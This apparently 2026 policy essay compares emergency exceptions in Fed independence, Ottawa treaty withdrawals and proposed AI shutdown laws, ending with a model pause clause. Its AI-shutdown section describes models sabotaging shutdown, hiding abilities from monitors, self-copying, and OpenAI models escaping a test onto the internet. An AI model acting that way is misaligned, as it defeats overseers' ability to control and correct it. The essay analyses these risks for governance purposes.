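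Trump then tried again to remove Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook. In early August, ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that the White House had demanded a response from her. In October the White House set up a three-person committee of inquiry, and Trump told reporters that he would fire Cook if the committee recommended it (Saphir (2026), *Fed Governor Cook's lawyer denounces Trump's latest attempt to remove her*). Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" (Rugaber (2026), *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). In November both sides asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold (Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026)), and Cook then declined to appear before the committee (ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)). The hearing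 was set for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

The president has picked the people who will hear the charge, and he will act on what they tell him. The procedure formally satisfies the Court's demand for notice and a hearing, but whether it protects Cook depends on how high judges set the threshold for cause.

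The same day's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* may matter more to other oversight bodies. The Court held that presidents may fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, even when a statute says otherwise. The Fed kept its protection because the majority saw it as the successor to the national banks that Congress chartered in the country's early decades. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. An American AI regulator would have no comparable historical predecessor, so Congress probably could not protect its leaders from being fired as it protects Fed governors.

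### The Fed in late 2026

Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, replaced Jerome Powell as chairman in May. The Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation of Powell over his testimony about a building renovation, but dropped it in April after a judge threw out the subpoenas. Powell stayed on as a governor, much as Eccles had.

The Fed's new chairman has not delivered low interest rates, if that was what he was supposed to do. In September, as the war against Iran continued, the Fed raised its rate for the first time in more than three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, it held the rate at 3.75% to 4% by ten votes to two. Both dissenters wanted a further rise, including Cook, who was dissenting for the first time in four years on the board (Gioino, *For the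 first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, 2026).

Cook's vote is decent evidence that legal protection lets a governor defy the president, although she also has a reason to look independent because she says the charge against her is a pretext. The other ten votes are harder to interpret. Consumer prices in September were 3.7% higher than a year before, and Warsh said in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) that inflation had been above target for close to six years. An economist quoted by Gioino found the decision to hold "a bit hard to square" with the Fed's promises. The vote would look the same whether the committee was waiting for better data, as Warsh said, or yielding slightly to political pressure, as the central bank in Lohmann's model does after a moderate shock.

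### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Those with more independent central banks had lower inflation between 1955 and 1988, and their economies grew no more slowly. This matches the model, in which higher inflation brings no benefit. But countries whose voters hate inflation, such as Germany, may both set up independent banks and keep inflation low for other reasons. Many countries also made their central banks more independent in the 1990s, when inflation was falling nearly everywhere, so the effect of independence is hard to isolate.

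Newer research studies political pressure on central banks as well as the laws that protect them. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) used country reports on 118 banks from 2010 onwards and found that about one in ten faced political pressure in an average year. Inflation was higher where this happened, but politicians may also pressure a bank because the economy is already in trouble.

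Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) uses records of presidents' meetings and calls with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Most of these contacts were routine, so the study identifies political pressure using the period before the 1972 election, when Richard Nixon is known to have pressed the Fed's chairman for easy money. It estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by roughly 7% over the following decade and has no lasting effect on output. The estimate depends heavily on one president and on the assumption that pressure works the same way in other decades.

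Turkey is the starkest case. President Erdoğan, who says that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank then cut its rate from 19% to 14% in late 2021 while inflation was rising, and official inflation reached 85% in October 2022. War and energy prices contributed, but other energy importers had much lower inflation. Independence does not guarantee low inflation, which also passed 8% in 2022 in the United States and the euro area, where central bank leaders had not been dismissed.

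### What AI oversight lacks

The Fed targets 2% inflation, and a separate agency measures consumer prices every month. This arrangement is open to interference, as Trump showed in August 2025 when he fired the agency's head after a weak jobs report. But anyone can see that 3.7% inflation is above the target. No comparable figure exists for the risk from an AI model, and AI companies mostly set the thresholds and run the tests themselves.

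People also notice inflation every time they shop, and they punish governments for it. But when a company skips a safety test, usually nothing happens. It could skip ten in a row without an accident, and the tests would start to look like a waste of time. If skipping the eleventh led to harm, the public would learn of the mistake only if the harm was visible and somebody traced it to the model.

Financial markets respond even faster. On 21 April 2025, as Trump attacked Powell and his advisers studied how to fire him, American shares fell by more than 2% and the dollar dropped to a three-year low. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. Investors who lend to a government lose money if inflation rises, so they demand higher interest as soon as they fear it, which raises borrowing costs for a government that overrides its central bank. This check is unreliable. Markets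 barely moved when Trump announced Cook's dismissal four months later, perhaps because investors expected the courts to stop him.

Shareholders in an AI company gain from an early release, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares. Anthropic's share price rose when the company delayed its training run, but a delay that cost it the lead would be a harder test of shareholders' support. An AI company also can't always undo a mistake. The Fed can reverse a bad decision on interest rates at its next meeting, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot get them back.

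## Withdrawals from the landmine ban treaty

The Federal Reserve gave up control of interest rates during a war and regained it within six years of the peace, but mine injuries cannot be reversed, and mines keep exploding for decades after the soldiers have left. Most governments therefore agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, in a treaty that no member can leave while it is fighting a war. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five countries left while still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, announced that it had suspended the treaty.

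### A ban written for wartime

The Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on, touches or comes near them, but not mines designed for vehicles. Earlier UN talks had produced only modest limits because every country had to agree and the heaviest users refused. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks. At the end of a conference in October 1996, he invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months and sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed, and the treaty took effect in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

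The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, usually called the Ottawa Convention, commits each party "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. Each party has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields. Article 19 forbids reservations, which let a state join a treaty but exempt itself from part of it. Article 20 lets a party withdraw by sending a full explanation to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the state is then engaged in an armed conflict, when the conflict ends.

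The treaty allows exceptions only to the deadline for clearing mined land. A party that cannot finish within ten years may request up to ten more, and a majority of the parties voting decides. The treaty has no similar procedure for using mines, and no equivalent of the derogation that human rights treaties allow in emergencies.

The treaty is this strict because a commander under attack gains the most from mines, while many of the people they injure are farmers and children who return after the fighting. Hardly any government wants to lay mines in peacetime, so a ban that lapsed in war would forbid very little. Other treaties on the conduct of war postpone withdrawal in the same way. During the negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a right to leave when its supreme national interests were at stake. The other governments refused, and the United States did not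 sign.

### The five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. According to the Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*, they argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland followed a few weeks later. The United Nations' treaty register gives these dates:

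| Country | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Estonia cited "the deteriorated security situation" as its reason in its notice, which is reproduced in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025). Poland condemned the conduct of Russia and Belarus in its notice. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, had been more specific in December 2024. Mines made for vehicles do little against soldiers on foot, and, according to Calibre Defence, he told Reuters that Russia's infantry assaults in Ukraine were a reason to look at anti-personnel mines again.

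According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the five withdrawals are the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All were lawful. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania do not intend to lay mines in peacetime, but they want them available for a fortified belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus.

The six months' notice meant that an enemy could block each country's withdrawal by attacking during that period. If Russia had attacked Poland in January 2026, Poland's withdrawal would not have taken effect in February, and the ban would have applied to it for the whole war. A government that wants the option of using mines in a war therefore has to give notice at least six months before the war starts, without knowing when that will be.

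### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine joined the treaty in 2005. On 29 June 2025, President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawing from it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), but withdrawal could not take effect during the war. Parliament instead passed a law on 15 July suspending Ukraine's participation in the treaty. Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* reports that 299 deputies voted for the law, and that the suspension lasts until Russia's aggression has completely stopped. Ukraine's one-sentence notice to the UN dated the suspension from 17 July, the day before the UN received it.

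The Foreign Ministry argued that the treaty restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself, while Russia could use as many mines as it liked. Ukraine's legal argument relied on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that lets a state suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine said it had joined the mine ban trusting the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine.

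Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), written with a Harvard law clinic, argues that Ukraine could have foreseen some war when it joined, and that the ban is meant for war. Robert Kolb, an international lawyer in Geneva, questions the first point in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He writes that the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have. But he adds that no international tribunal has accepted an argument from changed circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force, and that the treaty's words "never under any circumstances" make the argument even harder to make.

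Kolb also considers a simpler defence, that a state allowed to leave a treaty must also be allowed to suspend it, which is a smaller step. He replies that suspension would then have to meet the same conditions as withdrawal, so it too would not take effect until the war ended. Ukraine cannot justify suspension by Russia's conduct either, because a state can suspend a treaty over a serious breach only if the offender is a party, and Russia is not. Even with a valid justification, Ukraine could not have suspended the treaty immediately, because the Vienna Convention normally gives the other parties three months to object.

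Several parties objected, including Norway, Switzerland, Austria, Belgium, New Zealand and Colombia. In December 2025 the yearly meeting of the parties adopted a report with the sentence "The Convention does not allow the suspension of its operation" (quoted in Norwegian People's Aid, *States Parties Affirm*). The meeting called on Ukraine to keep working within the treaty but imposed no penalty.

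In November 2026 the yearly Landmine Monitor report found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukraine treats its duties under the treaty as paused, but the other parties regard it as a member in breach. The treaty gives them few penalties to impose. They can ask a government for an explanation, send up to nine experts to investigate, and recommend remedies by a two-thirds vote. A country wanting to sue Ukraine would first have to establish that it could do so without being a victim of the breach, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief from an Estonian defence institute.

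The objectors have the better legal argument, but that does not mean Ukraine was wrong to want mines. Russia, which has a much larger army and never accepted the ban, was using mines against Ukraine on Ukrainian land. If overriding the ban is ever justified, this case is a strong candidate. Ukraine could have admitted that the treaty forbade mines, used them anyway and accepted judgement afterwards, as Oren Gross proposes for officials who break the law in a crisis. That would have left the rule intact for everyone else. Ukraine instead claimed a right to suspend the treaty, which any other party at war could then claim too.

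Suspensions can also last for years. In 2007, Russia suspended its participation in a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, and it formally left only in 2023.

### The military case and the civilian record

Minefields slow an attacker and steer it towards places where artillery and drones are waiting. After losing more than 6,000 square kilometres in 2022, Russian forces built a line of trenches, obstacles and dense minefields over 800 kilometres long. Delval and Rogers credit this line with a significant part in stopping Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023. They acknowledge that their military discussion covers landmines in general. The treaty already permits the anti-vehicle mines that stop tanks, so the success of the Russian line does not show how much the banned anti-personnel mines contributed.

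Landmine Monitor counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the most since 2020, and 84% of them were civilians. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half, to 1,602, as people went home after the fall of the Assad government. The treaty's drafters had this delayed harm in mind. The overall total is imprecise evidence about the ban, however, because it includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs.

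The treaty's own results are clearer. Countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of states with land contaminated by anti-personnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Some of this progress would have happened anyway as wars ended, but governments rarely destroy usable weapons unless they have promised to.

The Baltic states could reduce the danger by laying mines only in marked fields on their own territory and using mines that destroy themselves after a set time, though some would fail to do so. Most of the people at risk would be their own citizens, so their governments have a reason to be careful that an invading army lacks. On this evidence, narrow use on a fortified border is defensible. The harm to the treaty is harder to measure, because the next country to leave may be less careful.

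### Did the exit rule push countries out early?

Delval and Rogers think the neighbours learned from Ukraine's position and left while they still lawfully could. The incentives support this explanation, since a government that thinks war is becoming more likely has reason to leave early, even if it would prefer to stay until the danger is certain.

The five countries also had other reasons to leave, so the exit rule probably affected when they left more than whether they wanted to. The treaty bans owning mines as well as using them, so a country that could leave on the first day of a war would still have no mines to lay. A former Finnish defence minister called membership a strategic mistake in 2014, and political parties in Lithuania and Estonia proposed leaving in 2022. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and objected to Ukraine's suspension.

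A longer notice period, such as three years, would make early exits harder, but it might also deter cautious governments from joining. Kolb worries that the present rule may already do so. The treaty now has 162 parties. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined since early 2025, although none of them faces a threat from Russia.

### Three exit clauses for an AI treaty

Suppose two countries, A and B, ban AI training runs above a certain size. In this invented example, A loses nothing if both obey. If both break the ban, A loses 40 from the dangers of a race. If B trains in secret while A still obeys, A loses 200. In some years there is a crisis in which A's intelligence service finds signs of a secret run in B. In half of these crises, B really is training in secret.

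During a crisis, A loses an average of 0.5 × 200 = 100 if it obeys. If it leaves, it loses 40, because B then starts training too if it had not already. A will therefore leave if it can.

Suppose first that either country may leave at any time with a few days' notice. A stays in calm years and leaves in a crisis, for a loss of 40. In half of those crises B was innocent, and a false alarm has ended the treaty.

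Under a clause like Ottawa's, nobody can leave during a crisis, so A loses 100 in each one. If the chance of a crisis is 20%, A loses 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average by staying and 40 by leaving now, so it stays. If the chance rises to 50%, A loses 50 on average by staying, so it leaves at once, and the ban ends before anyone has broken it. Leaving is the better choice for A whenever the chance of a crisis is above 40%.

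A third clause would let A suspend its duties only after outside inspectors confirm that B is training, and only until B stops. Suppose inspection takes two months, and the delay adds 20 to A's losses if B is training. A crisis then causes a loss of 60 half the time and no loss the other half, or 30 on average.

| Exit clause | A's average loss if a crisis has a 20% chance | A's average loss if it has a 50% chance | What A does |
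|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at any time | 8 | 20 | Stays until a crisis, then leaves |
| No exit during a crisis | 20 | 40 | Stays at 20%, leaves immediately at 50% |
| Suspend after inspectors confirm a breach | 6 | 15 | Stays, and suspends only if B is guilty |

The third clause does best here because the example assumes that inspectors are always right. If they missed half of all secret runs, A's expected loss in a crisis would be 0.5 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 200) = 65. A would then prefer the freedom to leave, and under the third clause it would quit early once the chance of a crisis passed about 62%. The example also assumes that B is equally likely to cheat under each clause. This makes the Ottawa rule look better than it should, because B gains more from cheating when A cannot respond. Other countries might still prefer that rule if they think one country racing is safer for them than two.

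The Ottawa Convention's investigation procedure would be too slow for an AI treaty. If every step took its full time, experts would finish their visit roughly ten weeks after the first complaint, and the leading American AI companies are only a few months apart in capability. An AI treaty would therefore need inspectors with standing access to data centres. It would also have to name who decides that a crisis has begun, because outsiders can usually see an armed conflict but not a secret training run. Under an Ottawa-style clause, a country with the power to declare a crisis could stop its rivals from leaving the treaty.

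None of the three clauses would have solved Ukraine's problem, which was a rival outside the treaty. A breach clause does not apply to a country that never joined, and inspectors have no right to enter it. Drafters preparing an AI treaty for use in a crisis could also allow suspension after a confirmed training run by a non-member. Without inspections, they would have to accept weaker proof, perhaps satellite images and records of chip purchases.

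An AI ban would give countries less reason to withdraw years ahead to prepare than the mine ban gave Estonia and Poland. Countries could keep their data centres for permitted work, so one released from its duties could start a large training run within weeks. The same data centres would also make it easier to cheat.

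## Proposals for AI rules that hold in an emergency

Exit clauses and the powers a government may need in a crisis are easier to write before the crisis than during it. In June and July 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed laws that would let a minister shut down an AI system.

### Emergency powers written in advance

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 U.S. House bill, would require the largest AI developers to keep the technical ability to stop their models, cut off users and shut a system down completely. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a "covered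 incident" had occurred. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

An incident counts if a model:

- sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hides its abilities or intentions from monitoring
- does something its developer did not intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- pursues a goal its developer did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

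A supporter quoted by Ted Lieu's office said no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The June directive against Anthropic would probably not have met the bill's test, because Fable had not pursued its own goals or caused any known harm.

The bill is poorly suited to the Hugging Face breach. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but Lieu's published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the models escaped onto the internet, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". It also covers only technology that a company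 makes available to others, which may exclude unreleased models such as the prototype that took part in the attack.

In other respects the trigger is too broad. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario does not require harm, so a coding agent that changed a safety setting without permission could meet it. A Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company could probably find such an incident.

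A shutdown order would have no end date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. It could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Commerce's controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order might end before the judges heard the case.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the technical objection that a capable model may copy itself, hide its motives or disable the switch. The bill would make officials check that a company had carried out an order, but it does not require practice shutdowns beforehand. Nor can any switch recall a model whose weights are public. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that businesses could suddenly lose a model they rely on. The bill tells the Secretary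 to consider letting them move to a backup or an earlier version. Such a fallback would also make a justified shutdown easier to order, because officials would have less disruption to fear.

The British proposal has a narrower trigger and stronger reporting duties. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with eleven colleagues from several parties as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would let a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centre operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises.

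The amendment sets no time limit, and a data centre could not reopen until its operator had investigated the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Operators could ask the High Court to cancel the government's measures and order compensation, but only if the government had used its enforcement powers against them. An operator that obeyed at once would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, which rarely leads to damages.

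The power would also apply only within Britain, which depends mostly on American models that companies can run elsewhere. In the Commons debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah cited Washington's order against Fable 5, issued four days earlier, as a reason to worry about decisions made abroad.

In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government tabled its own clause on 19 October and left the details to later regulations and consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign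 AI firms*, objected that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Parliament would probably have one day to examine it. Writing a power before an emergency has little benefit if ministers introduce it at the last stage and postpone deciding when it applies.

The European Union's AI Act already has an emergency clause, but it loosens a safeguard instead of stopping a system. The act requires companies to put "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort emergency patients or help control borders, through an assessment before anyone uses them. Article 46 lets a national regulator authorise a system before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life and health. In urgent cases, the police or civil protection authorities can start using a system and apply afterwards. If the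 regulator refuses, they must stop using it at once and discard its results.

Article 46 has two good features. The regulator may grant the exception only after concluding that the system meets the act's safety requirements, so the emergency shortens the procedure without lowering the standard. The regulator must also tell the other member states and the European Commission, which have 15 days to object. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the exception must be withdrawn. The clause has hardly any track record, because the high-risk rules were not due to apply until August 2026 and the Commission had already proposed to delay them. It also doesn't govern whether a company may train a dangerous model.

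| | US Kill Switch Act | UK amendment | EU AI Act, Article 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Proposed amendment | Law |
| Trigger | A covered incident, such as loss of control | Reasonable belief that AI contributed to a failure posing catastrophic risk | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State | National regulator; the Commission if someone objects |
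| Time limit | None | None | Limited period while the assessment continues |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit | High Court, for enforcement measures | Ordinary national and EU courts |
| How the power ends | Secretary or court lifts the order | Minister lifts it and the operator completes its investigation | Assessment finishes or regulator withdraws permission |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Commerce Secretary could still send another private letter under export law if the Secretary of Homeland Security found no covered incident. To prevent that, the bill would have to make its own procedure the only way to shut down a model in an emergency.

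### Agreements prepared for the next crisis

A shutdown law lets one government act, but a model can harm several countries at once. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, that binding international rules on frontier AI are nearly impossible now, mainly because the United States and China both put national advantage first. They think a serious AI crisis could briefly change this, and that governments should have agreements drafted beforehand.

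Such a draft would fix the main obligations, the technical terms and the general approach to compliance. Other parts, such as a duty to report attempts to design biological weapons with AI, would be modules that governments could choose to fit the crisis. The draft would rely on existing institutions for enforcement where possible. Governments could work on it without promising to sign, which makes it easier for them to take part now.

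The main precedent for these proposals is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A US-led draft had existed for years before enough governments supported it. No emergency produced that agreement, so it shows only that a ready draft saves time. Chernobyl is the better precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping one another after them. The negotiators built on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on both subjects in the previous two years.

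Wilkinson and colleagues compare three other crises. In the 2008 financial crisis, every major economy suffered at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to respond. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no international body was responsible. During the Covid pandemic, governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear and it harms the major powers about equally.

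Many plausible AI crises would not meet those conditions. If criminals used an American model to attack Chinese hospitals, the two governments would probably argue about blame, as they did over Covid. The draft would also leave governments to settle the hardest questions, such as how to enforce it and how far it may limit a country's sovereignty, when they adopt it. They would then be negotiating under pressure, when they are least likely to be careful.

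People could also use a prepared text to get something they already wanted, as German politicians used the shock over Ukraine to create an infrastructure fund. Publishing the draft early reduces this risk, because critics can object to it before an emergency frightens people. The draft could also expire after two years unless its parties renewed it. According to the paper, poorer countries had little part in writing the financial rules they had to live with after 2008, which is a reason to include them in the drafting.

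### Planning by capability

A ready agreement is of little use to a government that cannot tell whether a model has escaped its developer's control. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments stop preparing mainly for the crises they consider most likely. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Britain's national security assessment also leaves out risks more than two years away or with a yearly probability below 1 in 100,000.

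Their alternative starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, AI-assisted concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they write eight scenarios covering every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then list actions a government might need to take, each with a target, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether the action would help, whether the government could take it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also score how well it would work and how much it would harm others.

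Officials can then choose actions by different rules. A cautious rule picks actions that help in many scenarios and rarely do serious harm, while another picks only actions that would decide the outcome. In a pilot, activating government institutions and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the rule that counted only decisive actions, activating government institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of those 12 could ruin the response.

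The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team did the rating itself, so the numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide for policy. The method is still useful. In June, Commerce could take Fable offline within hours, but the public record does not show that anyone in government had first measured how much the bypass helped attackers. A team that could measure this in a day would be valuable in both a real emergency and a false alarm.

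The main danger is that a government can abuse a capability. A government that can seize data centres during a crisis can also seize them to silence a company, and in a scenario about concentration of power, the government itself may be the threat. Having raters score harm to others helps, provided the government does not choose all of them.

### Showing restraint to a rival state

A country's preparations at home can also alarm a rival, which may mistake emergency control of data centres for the start of a race. Cold War arms control offers some examples of how to reassure one.

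In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The following summer it let American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. This showed that a country can let outsiders check its restraint without a treaty, but the checks did not persuade the United States to join.

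Reciprocal steps worked better in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar measures. Both countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty, but there were no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had finished its part. The two countries did agree on verification for bombers. The United States cut up old B-52s and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that satellites could photograph them.

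A government could show restraint over AI by letting outsiders measure the electricity and chips in its largest data centres, which would make a very large training run hard to hide at those sites. It could not prove that it had no other sites. Idle chips can also be restarted within hours, whereas a dismantled B-52 bomber cannot be reassembled, and no government is likely to destroy its best chips to show restraint. Permits built into the chips and signed jointly with other countries would make restarting harder. Inspectors might learn more by examining the models themselves, but Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights.

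Standing inspections also give other governments a warning if the inspectors are expelled. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. Other governments could not agree on how to respond, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement that relied on inspectors would need a response to their expulsion planned beforehand.

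### Matched commitments and antitrust law

Companies could make a matched commitment, similar to the exchange of 1991. Each company would promise to pause only while named rivals keep the same promise, and none would be bound until enough of them had signed. This would remove the usual reason for refusing to go first.

In an invented example, two companies consider pausing training for 26 weeks. If both pause, each gains 8, because the lower risk is worth more than the lost revenue. If only one pauses, it loses 30 and its rival gains 15, spread evenly over the 26 weeks. If both keep training, they gain nothing. With separate promises, each company does better by training whatever the other does, so both train.

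With a matched commitment, the honest company resumes training as soon as it discovers the cheating. If that takes 4 weeks, the cheat gains only 15 × 4/26, or about 2.3, and would have done better to pause. If it takes 20 weeks, the cheat gains about 11.5, which is more than it would have gained by pausing. Cheating is worthwhile only if it goes undiscovered for more than about 14 weeks. Outside evaluators who can see the companies' training runs would therefore do more to sustain the arrangement than the wording of the promise.

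An emergency could end the whole arrangement, because one company's departure from the rules, even a justified one, would release all the others. The companies could agree that rivals may only match that departure, for instance by resuming one kind of training for the same 30 days. Developers that never signed, including those in China, would remain a problem, and a company might reasonably refuse to join without them.

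American antitrust law makes such agreements risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products limits what customers can buy. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. Companies may still slow down separately after watching one another, as long as they have not agreed to.

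The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected competitors who jointly ask the government for restrictive laws. A signed matched commitment would be much stronger evidence, and companies that lose such a case pay three times the damage. The suit may therefore discourage matched commitments even if it fails.

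Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies allowed to coordinate on safety could also use the meetings to divide up customers or keep out smaller rivals. But guidance binds only the regulators who give it, so customers could still sue.

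Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under those agreements. The government used it during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. An agreement in which each AI company pauses if the others do might qualify if officials found that it served national defence. But the companies would depend on the same government that had threatened to use another part of the act against Anthropic, and officials could withdraw their support when they wanted a model released.

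### A model emergency clause

Suppose a company has promised not to train or release models above a certain level of danger until its safeguards meet a published standard. The following clause sets out when the company may depart from that promise, and an outside panel of seven applies it. Panel members serve fixed terms, hold no shares in the company and cannot be dismissed by it during an emergency.

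1. The company may suspend the pause only if four members find a sudden, serious threat to people outside the company, and find that suspending the pause would reduce the total harm. Lost revenue, customers or staff do not count as a threat. The panel has 72 hours to decide, and silence means no.
2. During a suspension, the company must keep its protections for model weights, its monitoring, its filters against help with weapons and its evaluators' access. Nobody may waive these.
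3. A suspension ends after 30 days, or sooner if four members vote to end it. The pause then applies again, including to models trained during the suspension.
4. The first 30-day renewal takes five votes, and every later one takes six.
5. The company must publish the votes and reasons within seven days. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but its evaluators must see them.
6. The company may change this clause only with six months' public notice, and no change takes effect during a suspension.

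The rising vote requirement adapts Ackerman's proposal for national emergencies. It takes two of the seven members to end a long suspension, so no single member can extract concessions from the company by threatening to end one.

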